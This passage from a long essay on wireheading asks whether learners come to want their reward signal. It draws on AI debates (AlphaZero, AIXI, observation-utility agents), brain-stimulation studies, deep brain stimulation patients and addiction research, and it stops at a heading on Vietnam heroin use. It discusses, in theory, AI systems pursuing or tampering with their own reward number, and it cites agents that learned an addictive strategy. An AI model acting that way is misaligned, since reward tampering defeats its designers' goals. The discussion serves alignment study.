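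The second network pursues reward flexibly, by doing whatever has recently been rewarded. This is good evidence that reinforcement can produce more than fixed habits. It is less clear that the network wants the reward signal, because pulling the rewarded lever and getting the reward always go together here, and the network never has a chance to produce the signal by other means. The result also depends on the network seeing its past rewards, and Ngo expects that AI systems usually won't see theirs.

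Turner and Gwern disagreed more sharply about AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system. It searches possible moves and uses a trained network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Turner says that most of its skill comes from the network's estimates, which might track winning, capturing pieces or something stranger, so the system as a whole does not aim directly at reward. Gwern answers that the network only stores results so that the search has less to compute. With enough search, the system finds out when capturing a piece is a bad move and corrects the estimate. As evidence that systems of this kind aim only at winning, he notes that Go programs that are ahead give up territory to make victory more certain, because their reward depends only on whether they win, not on the margin.

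Demski's box helps explain AlphaZero's search, which applies the rule for winning to imagined positions. The search does not predict what a scoring machine will report, and none of its branches includes the move "rewrite the score". AlphaZero can therefore pursue nothing but reward in Gwern's sense and still behave like an observation-utility agent. Turner grants that a system whose search aimed directly at a predicted reward signal would be a reward-maximiser, and gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power. The dispute is thus partly over whether "reward" means the outcome that the rule describes or the number that the rule produces, and an agent would wirehead only if it pursued the number.

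A commenter who had studied dopamine and decision-making applied Gwern's view to people. He thinks people plan for reward but do it badly, because they imagine a few vivid outcomes and give them too much weight. Someone might refuse to enter Nozick's machine because the thought of a grieving family is so painful that it outweighs a lifetime of pleasures too numerous to picture. If he is right, a better planner would be more willing to enter. On Turner's account, a better planner with goals other than reward would see the danger to those goals more clearly and be less willing. The surveys can't be used to tell which account is right, since a refusal is compatible with both.

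### When each mechanism should fail

Each explanation implies conditions under which a learner should come to want its reward signal. Electrodes, drugs and language model training create some of these conditions.

| What keeps the learner from the signal | When it should fail | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Credit goes to active thoughts | The learner already thinks about reward when reinforcement begins | Learners that know how their scoring works seek reward more |
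| Cues come before the signal | A distinct action comes just before the signal | Animals work hard for a lever that acts at once, and less hard as the delay grows |
| Earlier goals block later ones | The signal brings far more reward than expected, or earlier goals predict reward poorly | Strong stimulation creates a new want, while weak stimulation creates little |
| The learner cannot observe its reward | It sees the reward, or something very close to it | Systems that see their scores pursue them more |
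| Present values judge plans | The learner has felt the signal at first hand | The wish for the signal rises sharply with experience and only slightly with information |
| Present goals protect themselves | The learner lacks foresight, or has no other strong goals | Warned people with much to lose mostly stay away, while animals and people who do not foresee the effect do not |

If people who understood electrodes well were eager to have one before they had ever felt the effect, that would be evidence against Byrnes's account of present values and for the view that people plan for reward but do it badly. If people who had felt strong stimulation still preferred their ordinary lives, without anyone holding them back, Gao would need to explain why the reward system had not changed them. People might also work for the signal without much enjoying it. Dopamine may produce wanting separately from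 pleasure, so pressing a button thousands of times would not by itself show that a person or a rat had found what it liked best.

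## What brain-stimulation experiments show

An electrode can give an animal something close to its reward signal without the food, company or relief that normally causes it. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, came across this in the early 1950s. He was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a rat wandering around an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner then reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954) that rats would press a lever to stimulate themselves.

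The word "wireheading" came later, from science fiction. Larry Niven's stories of the 1960s and 1970s include people addicted to an electric current wired into the brain's pleasure centre, and "wirehead" became a name for such an addict. Writers on AI borrowed the word. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Olds and Milner's report the original wireheading paper and compares the rat's lever to a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets a learning agent raise the reward it observes.

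A rat that presses a lever to stimulate its brain may want the signal, want the sensation that comes with it, or press out of habit without wanting anything in particular.

### Rats at the pedal

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the basic experiment. When a rat stepped on a pedal, current flowed into its brain for at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and step on it again to get more. Rats that received no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because of the pedal's position in the box, and no more than about five times an hour after that. When the current was rewarding, rats stepped on the pedal at least 200 times an hour. With electrodes in the best places, the rate reached 7,000 an hour, or almost two a second. Some rats kept up about 5,000 an hour in daily sessions for months.

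The rats began to look for stimulation only after they had felt it. After the first burst, a rat with a well-placed electrode began sniffing in the corners and handling whatever was in its way until it stepped on the pedal again. After two or three presses, it stopped exploring and stayed at the pedal.

To test whether a small box with a pedal in it simply produced a compulsion to press, Olds made hungry rats run through a maze for stimulation. By the end, they ran as fast as hungry rats running for food. On the first run of each day, they had received no stimulation since the day before, yet their time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50 on the second, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth. If each burst had merely created a brief urge for another, they would have been slow on every first run. They had apparently learned where to find something they wanted, although habit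 could explain some of the speed, and the maze results don't show whether they wanted the brain event or the way it felt.

In another experiment, rats could stimulate their own brains three times at one lever, then had to cross a floor that shocked their feet to get three more stimulations at a lever on the other side. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for food.

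How much stimulation the rats wanted depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode further forward pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day.

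Rats do not always want as much current as they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that both delivered stimulation. Each press of one lever also raised the current slightly, and each press of the other lowered it. The rats switched between the levers, one for four hours and the other for six, and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. But stronger current can spread to parts of the brain where stimulation is unpleasant, so a rat might avoid it even if it wanted as much reward as possible.

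Hunger and sex hormones changed how hard rats worked for brain stimulation. At some sites, hungry rats pressed faster than full ones. One castrated rat worked for a weak current when its testosterone was high, but ignored a current almost four times as strong when its testosterone was low. Among 16 rats, those that pressed more when hungry tended to press less after testosterone, and vice versa. Olds concluded that the current was exciting cells that normally respond to food or sex. If so, these rats were getting something close to primary reward.

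### Stimulation instead of food

In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats about an hour a day to press levers for food or brain stimulation, with no other chance to eat. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, nearer the front of the brain, kept eating.

One possible explanation was that the current took away their hunger. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this with 16 rats that had half an hour a day to drink. One lever delivered water, and another on the opposite wall delivered stimulation. Over four days, eight of the rats almost completely neglected the water. When the researchers repeated the experiment with food, the same eight neglected the food, and the other eight kept pressing for it.

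The researchers had recorded when each rat stimulated itself. They then disconnected the stimulation lever and played the same pattern of current back into the rat's brain while it pressed for food or water. If the current had taken away hunger and thirst, the rats should have eaten and drunk less. They did not, so the rats had earlier neglected food and water because they preferred to spend the time pressing for stimulation.

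Seven of the eight rats that deprived themselves had electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle, which carries nerve fibres through the hypothalamus. The eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The eight had also pressed faster for stimulation than the others before they had to choose, so Rossi and Stutz could not tell whether the location mattered in itself or only because stimulation there was more rewarding.

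Rats also starve themselves for stimulation only if their feeding time is severely restricted. Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer found in the 1960s that rats with food, water and stimulation available around the clock still ate, slept and kept up their weight. A rat that can eat for only half an hour a day has to give up stimulation now to avoid hunger later, and it probably cannot plan that far ahead. The rats that starved had already felt the stimulation and wanted it more than food at the time, but unlike someone deciding whether to enter Nozick's machine, they never weighed it against the rest of their lives.

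### Mice that keep pressing despite shocks

Electric current excites every kind of nerve fibre near the electrode, whereas optogenetics lets researchers make only the dopamine neurons fire. Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics to create false prediction errors. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons by pressing a lever. All the mice learned quickly, and most sessions ended early because the mice had used up the 80 stimulations allowed in two hours.

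The researchers trained the mice for 12 days, then measured their usual rate of pressing over three more sessions. Next, they added a half-second foot shock to every third stimulation and used a new cue to warn the mice of it. They repeated the experiment with other mice that pressed for cocaine or sugar water. In the table, mice that "kept pressing" cut their intake by less than 20%, and mice that "stopped" cut it by more than 80%.

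| Reward for pressing | Mice | Kept pressing | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The researchers chose a shock just strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar, and these mice had plenty of other food, so the comparison with sugar is less informative than the one with cocaine. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation may be much more addictive than any drug, because drugs also act on many other parts of the brain.

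The mice that kept pressing despite the shocks did not seem to want stimulation more than the other mice did. They had pressed about as often during training, and they gave up at a similar point in a test where each stimulation required more presses than the last. They were also as quick to pull their tails out of hot water, so they felt pain normally. By the end of training, however, they made more useless presses in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it. This impatience was absent at the start, which suggests that the resistance to shocks developed at least partly through experience.

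They also had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes important in making decisions. When the researchers quietened this region with a drug in another 16 mice, only 5 kept pressing through the shocks. In a later round without the drug, 14 did. All 16 had the drug first, so practice may explain some of the increase, but 5 of 16 is also well below the two-thirds of the original group that persisted.

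In 2018 the same laboratory in Geneva traced the difference to the connection between the orbitofrontal cortex and the upper part of the striatum. *Drugs of abuse*, from the laboratory's research network, NCCR-Synapsy, reports that 60% of the mice kept pressing and 40% quickly stopped, even though they were genetically identical. The connection was more active in the mice that kept pressing. Strengthening it made a mouse that had stopped become compulsive, and weakening it made a compulsive mouse stop.

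Some of the mice may have continued because the shocks bothered them less. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that mice willing to work equally hard for stimulation also differed in whether they persisted despite shocks. In the mice that persisted, the shock produced a weaker response in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps trigger defensive reactions. Suppressing activity in this area made cautious mice persist, and activating it made persistent mice stimulate themselves less. Enduring shocks is therefore an unreliable measure of how much an animal wants the signal.

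The mice may also have pressed out of habit, though several results count against a rigid one. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, experimenters swapped the lever that worked with the one that did not, and the three mice they tested changed their preference. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014), mice soon pressed less once the stimulation stopped. But neither result shows that the mice were thinking of the signal. A mouse that had only learned how attractive each lever was would also switch, because the stimulation would start to make the new lever more attractive.

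Cues that accompany the stimulation also acquire some of its attraction. Pascoli's mice saw a flashing light with each stimulation, and a month after their last session, they pressed eagerly for the light alone. In *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, rats made many more unnecessary responses when stimulation came with a cue than when it came without one.

In *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher and his co-authors note a conflict in the evidence. During dopamine self-stimulation, the cortex seems to exert stronger control over goal-directed actions, whereas much other addiction research suggests that habits take over as the cortex loses control. They think part of the explanation may be that seeking a drug and taking it are different kinds of behaviour.

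### Natural firing rates and faster ones

Steinberg's rats learned from artificial bursts of dopamine, and the Geneva mice worked to get them. Samuel Millard, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), tested whether a dopamine signal that teaches an animal is also something the animal wants when the neurons fire at their normal rates. They released a preprint in 2022 and published the study in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024. *Study sheds new light on the contribution of dopamine to reinforcement learning* (Fadelli, 2024) describes the experiment.

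The experiment had three stages. Rats first heard two sounds, such as a click and white noise, one followed by a food pellet and the other by stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Next, the rats learned that one lever gave pellets and another gave stimulation. Finally, the researchers played the sounds while both levers were available but neither gave anything. If a sound makes a rat think of a particular outcome, the rat should press the lever that used to produce that outcome. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer.

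For six rats, the stimulation made dopamine neurons fire 20 times a second, which is within their natural range. These rats pressed hard for pellets but not for stimulation. In the final test, the pellet sound made them press the pellet lever, while the stimulation sound had no such effect. As training went on, however, both sounds made them move around more, by about the same amount, so they had learned something about the sound that came before stimulation.

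Another five rats received stimulation 50 times a second, faster than the neurons normally fire. They worked hard for both rewards, and in the final test each sound made them press the matching lever.

This is better evidence of a goal than lever-pressing alone. The rats had never heard the sounds while learning to press, so no habit connected the sounds with the lever, and the only link between them was the outcome they shared. At the higher rate, the rats seem to have had an idea of the stimulation and to have pressed to get it, but only after experiencing it many times.

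They may have had a sensation in mind. The UCLA researchers think the brain represents the fast stimulation as a specific sensory event, much as it represents the taste of a pellet. *Optoception* reports that mice could use stimulation of several brain areas as a cue for where to go, and did so equally well whether or not they would press a lever to get it. So an animal can feel stimulation without wanting it, and if it does want the stimulation, it may want the sensation itself.

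Sharpe concludes, consistent with her earlier experiments, that dopamine neurons do not make things valuable in everyday life. She suggests that drugs may become goals because they make the neurons fire faster than normal. On this view, an animal learns from its dopamine signal all day without the signal being worth seeking, which supports the modest conclusion that the signal need not become the goal. But making the same neurons fire two and a half times as fast was enough to turn stimulation into a goal, so the animal's indifference to the signal depends on the signal staying weak.

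Twenty firings a second may not be a fixed limit. With only five or six rats in a group, a modest effect at the lower rate could have gone unnoticed. The Geneva mice worked eagerly for pulses at 20 a second, although each press gave them 30 bursts over about 15 seconds, far longer than a natural response to food. Yang's mice worked for three seconds of stimulation at that rate, so duration probably matters as well as speed.

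Weixing Pan and others at the neuroscience laboratory Dudlab disagree more directly with the UCLA result. They report that stimulation at the moment of reward, matched to natural levels, can be enough to make an animal seek reward and keep seeking it. Stimulation in place of a cue did not have this effect. But stimulation could strengthen an action without becoming its goal, and only the UCLA experiment included the transfer test.

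### Evidence against a simple dopamine account

Self-stimulation seems easy to explain if dopamine bursts act as prediction errors. A laser that makes dopamine neurons fire creates an error directly, and unlike the error from juice, this one may not shrink as the animal learns what to expect.

If each stimulation adds a fixed error of 2 units and the learning rate is 0.2, the value of pressing rises by 0.4 every time, to 4 units after ten presses and 40 after a hundred, until it reaches whatever maximum the brain allows. A drop of juice worth 2 units would raise the value of pressing only to 2, where the error disappears. A rat that earns weak stimulation should therefore work faster and faster until it reaches its limit, just as it would for strong stimulation.

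Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues, in *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, looked for this acceleration and did not find it. Their rats worked at a steady pace that depended on the strength of the stimulation, and medium stimulation produced a medium pace. This was true of 26 rats that worked for electrical stimulation and 9 that worked for stimulation by light. Dopamine in the striatum still rose after each stimulation, so a fading signal does not explain the steady pace.

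Peter Dayan, who helped develop the prediction-error account, has suggested how it could still be correct. Dopamine neurons that the laser does not reach might fire less as the rat comes to expect the stimulation, and this could cancel the extra firing in the others. Shizgal and colleagues think this would be difficult, because dopamine neurons normally fire only three to five times a second, so their firing rate cannot fall far. Their own evidence is also limited, since they measured dopamine and behaviour together in only two rats.

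Electrical stimulation may not depend mainly on dopamine neurons. The dopamine fibres in the medial forebrain bundle are thin and uninsulated, so exciting them takes a lot of current. Measurements of how fast the fibres responsible for the rewarding effect carry signals, and how soon they recover, suggest that these fibres are thicker and insulated. The effects of the current also add to those of sugar water in the mouth, as if the current were another source of the same reward. Shizgal and colleagues therefore consider whether the electrode supplies r, the reward in the formula, instead of the prediction error. That would explain the steady pace, but dopamine release should then have faded as the rat learned, and it did not.

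Another study of rats, *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, concluded that reward from brain stimulation need not pass through dopamine neurons to affect behaviour. Shizgal proposed in a lecture, summarised in McGill University's *Heretical thoughts about the role of dopamine neurons*, that electrical and optical stimulation may affect behaviour through separate routes that join only near the end.

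If he is right, the old electrode experiments are more relevant to AI than the newer work with lasers. An AI system's reward corresponds to primary reward, and electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle seem to have provided something like it. Many rats that could get this stimulation directly pursued it, sometimes in preference to food. Their behaviour fits the selection argument better than most people's does, although they began pursuing the stimulation only after receiving it from the experimenter or through an accidental press.

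### Heath's patients

Unlike rats, people can describe what stimulation is like, but much of the early human evidence comes from experiments that few ethics committees would now allow. Starting in 1950, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in the brains of dozens of patients, many of whom had schizophrenia.

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath described two men who could stimulate several places in their own brains by pressing buttons. One, who had narcolepsy, mostly chose the septal area. He said it felt good, as though he were building up to an orgasm, but the orgasm never came, which sometimes frustrated him. The stimulation also kept him awake, which gave him a practical reason to use it.

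The other man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that stimulated his thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain. It was not the most pleasant of his choices, and it made him irritable. He kept pressing because each stimulation brought him close to a memory that he wanted but could never quite recall. An observer who could only count his presses, as with a rat, would have concluded that he enjoyed stimulating this spot most.

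In 1972 Heath reported on a 24-year-old man, B-19, who pressed a button to stimulate his own brain as many as 1,500 times in three hours. He protested when the staff took the device away and pleaded to use it a few more times. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal. Kent Berridge, the psychologist who separates wanting from liking, doubts that the pleasure was very great. The stimulation made B-19 want sex and more stimulation but did not satisfy him, which would make sense if it produced mostly craving.

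Heath used the stimulation to try to change B-19's sexual orientation, and arranged for B-19 to have sex with a woman the researchers paid. Critics also objected that severely ill patients could not freely consent, and that Heath exposed them to brain surgery with little evidence that it would help. The reports are also less reliable because patients who depended on Heath for their care may have told him what they thought he wanted to hear, and most of what we know of their feelings comes from his own accounts.

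### Patients who control their own stimulation

The clearest human case of compulsive self-stimulation comes from ordinary medical treatment. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with severe chronic pain who could adjust the strength of the current from an electrode in a part of her thalamus that handles touch and pain. Soon after the operation, she found that the stimulation also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she kept the current high and added short bursts at the maximum, though they never led to orgasm.

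Over time she began stimulating herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get more current. She continued even though it sometimes made her heart race and caused anxiety attacks. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, then soon demanded it back.

She had wanted the device for pain relief, and she wanted the erotic sensation only after she had felt it. Pleasure was clearly part of the attraction at first. But when she pleaded with her family to take the device away, she was no longer simply choosing what she enjoyed, and by the later years craving seems to have outlasted much of the pleasure. Her pleas also suggest that her older goals had survived. She still cared about her family and her health, but could not act on this for long while the dial was within reach.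 Her electrode was not among the dopamine neurons, so the case shows what people may do for a powerful artificial reward, but does not establish that dopamine was the cause.

Surgeons have since implanted deep brain stimulators in well over 100,000 people, mainly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and reports of compulsive self-stimulation are very rare. Most of these patients value the stimulation because it steadies their hands or lets them walk, and they usually notice little else once a clinician has set it properly. The rarity of compulsive use is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it may seem, because surgeons seldom choose electrode sites for being rewarding, and patients can usually adjust the current only within limits set by the clinician.

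Stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum most closely associated with reward, is a better test. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues described three patients with severe depression who received it. Within about a minute of the current coming on, one man remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited the cathedral, and meant to go. He did not say his mood had improved. A woman said she wanted to take up bowling again. The current seems to have increased wanting without an immediate rush of pleasure. Both patients wanted to do things in the world, and neither asked for more current.

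Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins reported in 2012 on a 33-year-old German man who had the same kind of stimulation for severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. As his doctor raised the voltage, he became happier. At 5 volts he felt wonderful, but so overwhelmed by happiness that he feared losing control, and he preferred about 3 volts, which relieved his symptoms. The next day, before going home, he asked the doctor to raise the voltage a little so he would feel somewhat happier over the coming weeks. The doctor refused, and the man accepted this.

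The patient did not want happiness from an electrode until he had felt it. Afterwards he wanted more of it, but not as much as possible and not at the expense of everything else, which fits Byrnes's description of a weak wireheading drive. His choice would be stronger evidence against Gao's view of the reward system if he had gone home able to turn the voltage up to 5 volts himself.

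## What drug use and addiction show

Very few people have had an electrode that they could switch on themselves, but a large share of adults have smoked, drunk alcohol or taken some other drug that raises dopamine. Some of them become addicted, which means roughly that they keep taking the drug despite serious harm, often while saying that they want to stop. These people appear to have found a short cut to the reward signal and made that signal their goal. The third premise of the argument from the human case is about most people, so addiction is evidence against it only if a large share of those who try such drugs become addicted. What addicted people want also matters, because someone who craves cocaine may want the powder, the rush, an end to feeling ill, or the dopamine itself.

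### How the drugs raise dopamine

After a neuron releases dopamine, proteins on its surface soon pump most of it back in. Cocaine blocks these pumps, so the dopamine stays active longer. Nicotine excites dopamine neurons through receptors that normally respond to another brain chemical, acetylcholine. Heroin and other opioids work less directly, by quietening neurons that inhibit dopamine neurons. The neuroscientist David Redish points out in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) that opioids also activate receptors that signal pleasure, so heroin can increase liking as well as wanting.

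In each case a chemical raises dopamine, whether or not anything in the world has turned out better than expected. That makes drug use a form of wireheading, though a crude one, because the drug reaches the whole brain and changes much besides dopamine.

### An error that learning cannot cancel

An expected drop of juice produces no prediction error, but Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004) proposes that drugs always produce one, because they release dopamine however confidently the user expects them. In this model, the error after a dose is

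δ = max[γ(r + V(next)) − V(now) + D, D]

D is the extra surge of dopamine the drug causes, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities. The other symbols mean what they did before, except that the discount factor now applies to the reward as well. As the user comes to expect the drug, V(now) rises and the first quantity shrinks, but the error cannot fall below D.

Suppose a drug and a meal each bring a reward of 10, and the drug adds a surge of 1. The learning rate is 0.2, γ is 1, and nothing of value follows either. The first dose produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 + 1 = 11, which raises the value of taking the drug to 2.2. For the first ten doses, the drug's value stays only slightly above the meal's. The eleventh dose raises the drug's value above 10, and every later dose adds another 0.2.

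| Times taken | Value of the meal | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 27.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 207.9 |

A familiar meal worth 20 would beat the drug at first, but the 61st dose would put the drug ahead. The drug's value keeps growing because of the lower limit on the error, not because of the surge alone. If the drug only added 1 to every error, its value would level off at 11, because a user who expected 11 and got 10 would have an error of −1, which would cancel the surge.

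In Redish's simulations, the surge was only 0.025, compared with a reward of 1, so the drug began as an ordinary pleasure and slowly became compulsive. The simulated user kept responding to alternatives, taking the drug less often when the other reward was larger. A higher price also reduced drug use, but only about half as steeply as it reduced the pursuit of natural rewards. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. They stay finite if, for example, each dose makes dopamine 1% less effective.

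In this model, the value that keeps growing belongs to the situations that lead to the drug, such as a dealer's street corner or a lit pipe. Nothing in the model represents a desire for δ. If Redish is right, the dopamine signal has strengthened some of an addicted person's goals in the world far too much, but the person need not be any more interested in dopamine than the diner is.

### How the predictions fared

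The model implies that an experienced user's dopamine should rise twice, once at the cue and again when the drug arrives. Researchers have found both rises in rats taking cocaine, although later work located them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. *Disordered gambling* describes the tests in people as less conclusive. It also raises gambling as a difficult case for the model, since people become addicted to it without taking any drug.

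Another prediction of Redish's model did not fit the results of a 2010 experiment, as Redish accepts. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicted that the remaining lever would keep gaining value, because each smaller dose still released dopamine.

The prediction about blocking matters most here because blocking may help keep people from wanting the signal. If a drug always produces a prediction error, a new cue should become attractive even when an earlier cue already predicts the drug. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007, and their rats still showed blocking.

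Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, thought cocaine might be the wrong drug for the test. It makes dopamine linger but tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine strengthens their bursts. They gave 134 rats either food or infusions of nicotine. For ten days, some rats received the reward together with a light or a tone, while others received the reward and the cue separately. Over the next four days, a second cue accompanied the reward for all the rats. The researchers then gave the rats one lever that switched on the second cue and another that did nothing, and measured what share of presses went to the cue lever.

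With food, the share was 0.69 for rats that had no earlier cue to rely on and 0.59 for rats that had one, which is ordinary blocking. With nicotine, the shares were 0.55 and 0.57. Neither nicotine group did reliably better than the 0.5 expected from random pressing, so the similar shares don't show that blocking was absent. When rats learn almost nothing about a cue, the experiment can't test whether an earlier cue would have blocked the learning.

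Jaffe and colleagues therefore looked at the seven rats that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue, which scored 0.74 for the second cue as well. Seven rats is a very small sample, and rats chosen because they press a lot for one cue may press a lot for another for unrelated reasons. The result is weak support for the model, though Redish counted it as a success in a later review. The best evidence that extra dopamine can prevent blocking is still the direct stimulation experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, which involved no drug.

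Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the model to AI agents playing Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits itself. In one version, a "drug" fruit gave six times the reward of a seed but lengthened the snake by eight squares instead of one. The agents ate slightly more drug fruit than seeds, and scored less overall than agents for which the fruit was worthless. But the fruit was only a large immediate reward, so learning could cancel the prediction error it caused in the usual way. The agents had settled on a poor strategy, and Behzadan and colleagues suggest that more exploration would have helped.

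### How many users become dependent

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) uses a large US survey to estimate how many users of four drugs become dependent. Dependence is a diagnosis based on signs such as withdrawal, a need for larger doses and failed attempts to stop. Drug Policy Facts, a reference site, reproduces the estimates.

| Drug | Users surveyed | Dependent within ten years | Dependent at some point in life |
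|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% |

The figure for nicotine is inflated because the survey counted people as smokers only after about 100 cigarettes, but counted them as cocaine users after a single use. In an older US survey, which James Anthony and colleagues published in 1994, 32% of people who had used tobacco had become dependent on it, compared with 23% for heroin and 17% for cocaine.

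Worldwide, 331 million people used an illegal drug in 2024, or 6.2% of those aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). Anderson's *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated* (2026) puts the number of people with drug use disorders at 63 million, equal to about 19% of the number of users. That percentage is a snapshot, not a forecast for any one user, and it depends heavily on cannabis, which 256 million people used, compared with 25 million for cocaine. Only one in 12 people with a drug use disorder is in treatment, according to the UN drugs office's *World Drug Report 2026* (UNODC, 2026).

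Everyone in these surveys had felt the drug's effects, yet about four in five cocaine users never become dependent. Many of them took very little, though, and some probably stopped because they noticed how much they liked it. The surveys therefore show that a few experiences of a strong artificial reward usually don't make the signal a person's main goal, but they can't show what would happen to a typical person who took cocaine every day for a year.

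Nicotine is hard to give up even though it doesn't seem to be the most pleasurable drug. Jaffe and colleagues note that it is only a weak reward in laboratory animals and depends heavily on the cues that come with it. But a smoker who takes ten puffs from each of 20 cigarettes a day gets 200 small doses, each within seconds of lifting a hand. Few other rewards provide so many opportunities for credit assignment to link an action to its reward.

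### Cocaine or something else

In most early experiments on addiction, researchers put a rat in a bare box with a lever that delivered a drug. A rat that presses the lever for cocaine shows that it prefers cocaine to nothing. To measure how strong that preference is, experimenters can double the number of presses required for each successive dose, from one for the first to 1,024 for the eleventh. Rats will work harder for cocaine in this kind of test than for water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories.

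In 2007, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues reported an experiment in which rats chose in each trial between a lever for cocaine and a lever for a short drink of sweetened water, and 94% of the rats preferred the drink. Redish suggests that pressing repeatedly for one reward and choosing between two engage different systems in the brain. Repeated pressing may rely on habit, while a choice makes the rat compare outcomes. On that view, the question of what a rat really wants may have no single answer.

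The rats still preferred saccharin when Lenoir and colleagues raised the cocaine dose, so a low dose is unlikely to explain their choice. Delay is a more serious problem, because saccharin reaches the tongue at once, while cocaine from a vein takes several seconds to act on the brain. In 2021 Ahmed's laboratory reported that rats shifted towards cocaine when the sweet water was delayed too. The original result therefore partly reflects impatience, and it may not mean that sweetness is the greater reward. Delay could also help to explain why some rats neglected cocaine for saccharin while others neglected food for an electrode, which acts almost instantly.

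Some rats choose cocaine even when the alternative is immediate. Redish describes evidence that the same rats overvalue the drug in other tests, for instance by crossing an electrified floor to reach it. The choice also depends on the drug. When Lenoir and colleagues repeated the test with heroin in 2013, the share of rats that preferred it rose from 11% to 51% as their past consumption increased, but the share that preferred cocaine stayed near 15% however much they had taken.

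In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a drug and company. One lever delivered methamphetamine or heroin, and the other opened a door to another rat for a minute. The rats chose company about nine times in ten, including those that had earlier met the researchers' criteria for addiction. Raising the drug dose made little difference. Some rats went back to the drug when they had to wait for the door to open or were shocked for choosing it.

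The result may depend on the strain of animal. Venniro's group later found that female mice of one strain worked readily for company, while those of another common strain worked much less for it. Laboratory animals also usually have very little to do, so company may be worth more to them than to a wild rat or a person with a busy life.

In mice, cocaine and social contact can each displace a preference for the other. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction*, mice came to prefer a place where they had received cocaine four times, then lost that preference after four sessions of meeting another mouse in a different place. One further dose of cocaine did not restore the preference in the group as a whole, but four further doses did. When the order was reversed, four doses of cocaine eliminated a preference for the meeting place just as thoroughly. In this test, the mice's preference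 followed their more recent run of experience, whichever reward it involved.

Carl Hart and colleagues at Columbia University offered a similar choice to people who regularly smoked crack cocaine and were not looking for treatment. The participants lived on a hospital ward. Each morning they sampled that day's dose. Several times during the day, they could then choose either the same dose again or a reward they would receive when they left, which was $5 in cash or a shopping voucher. They usually chose the drug when the dose was large, but often took the money when it was small. Hart has said that when he raised the offer to $20, every participant took the cash.

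Choosing $20 over a dose could still reflect a desire for cocaine, since a participant who wanted as much as possible might take the money and buy crack later. But even that participant would have turned down a dose that was ready to smoke because of what the money could buy. The shopping vouchers avoid most of this problem, though participants gave up fewer doses for them than for cash. Clinics use the same principle when they give patients vouchers for drug-free urine samples, with real but incomplete success. The experiments make it hard to believe that a regular user will sacrifice anything for the next dose, but they do not show that $20 could compete with a habit outside the ward, where nobody offers money in place of a dose.

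### Soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam

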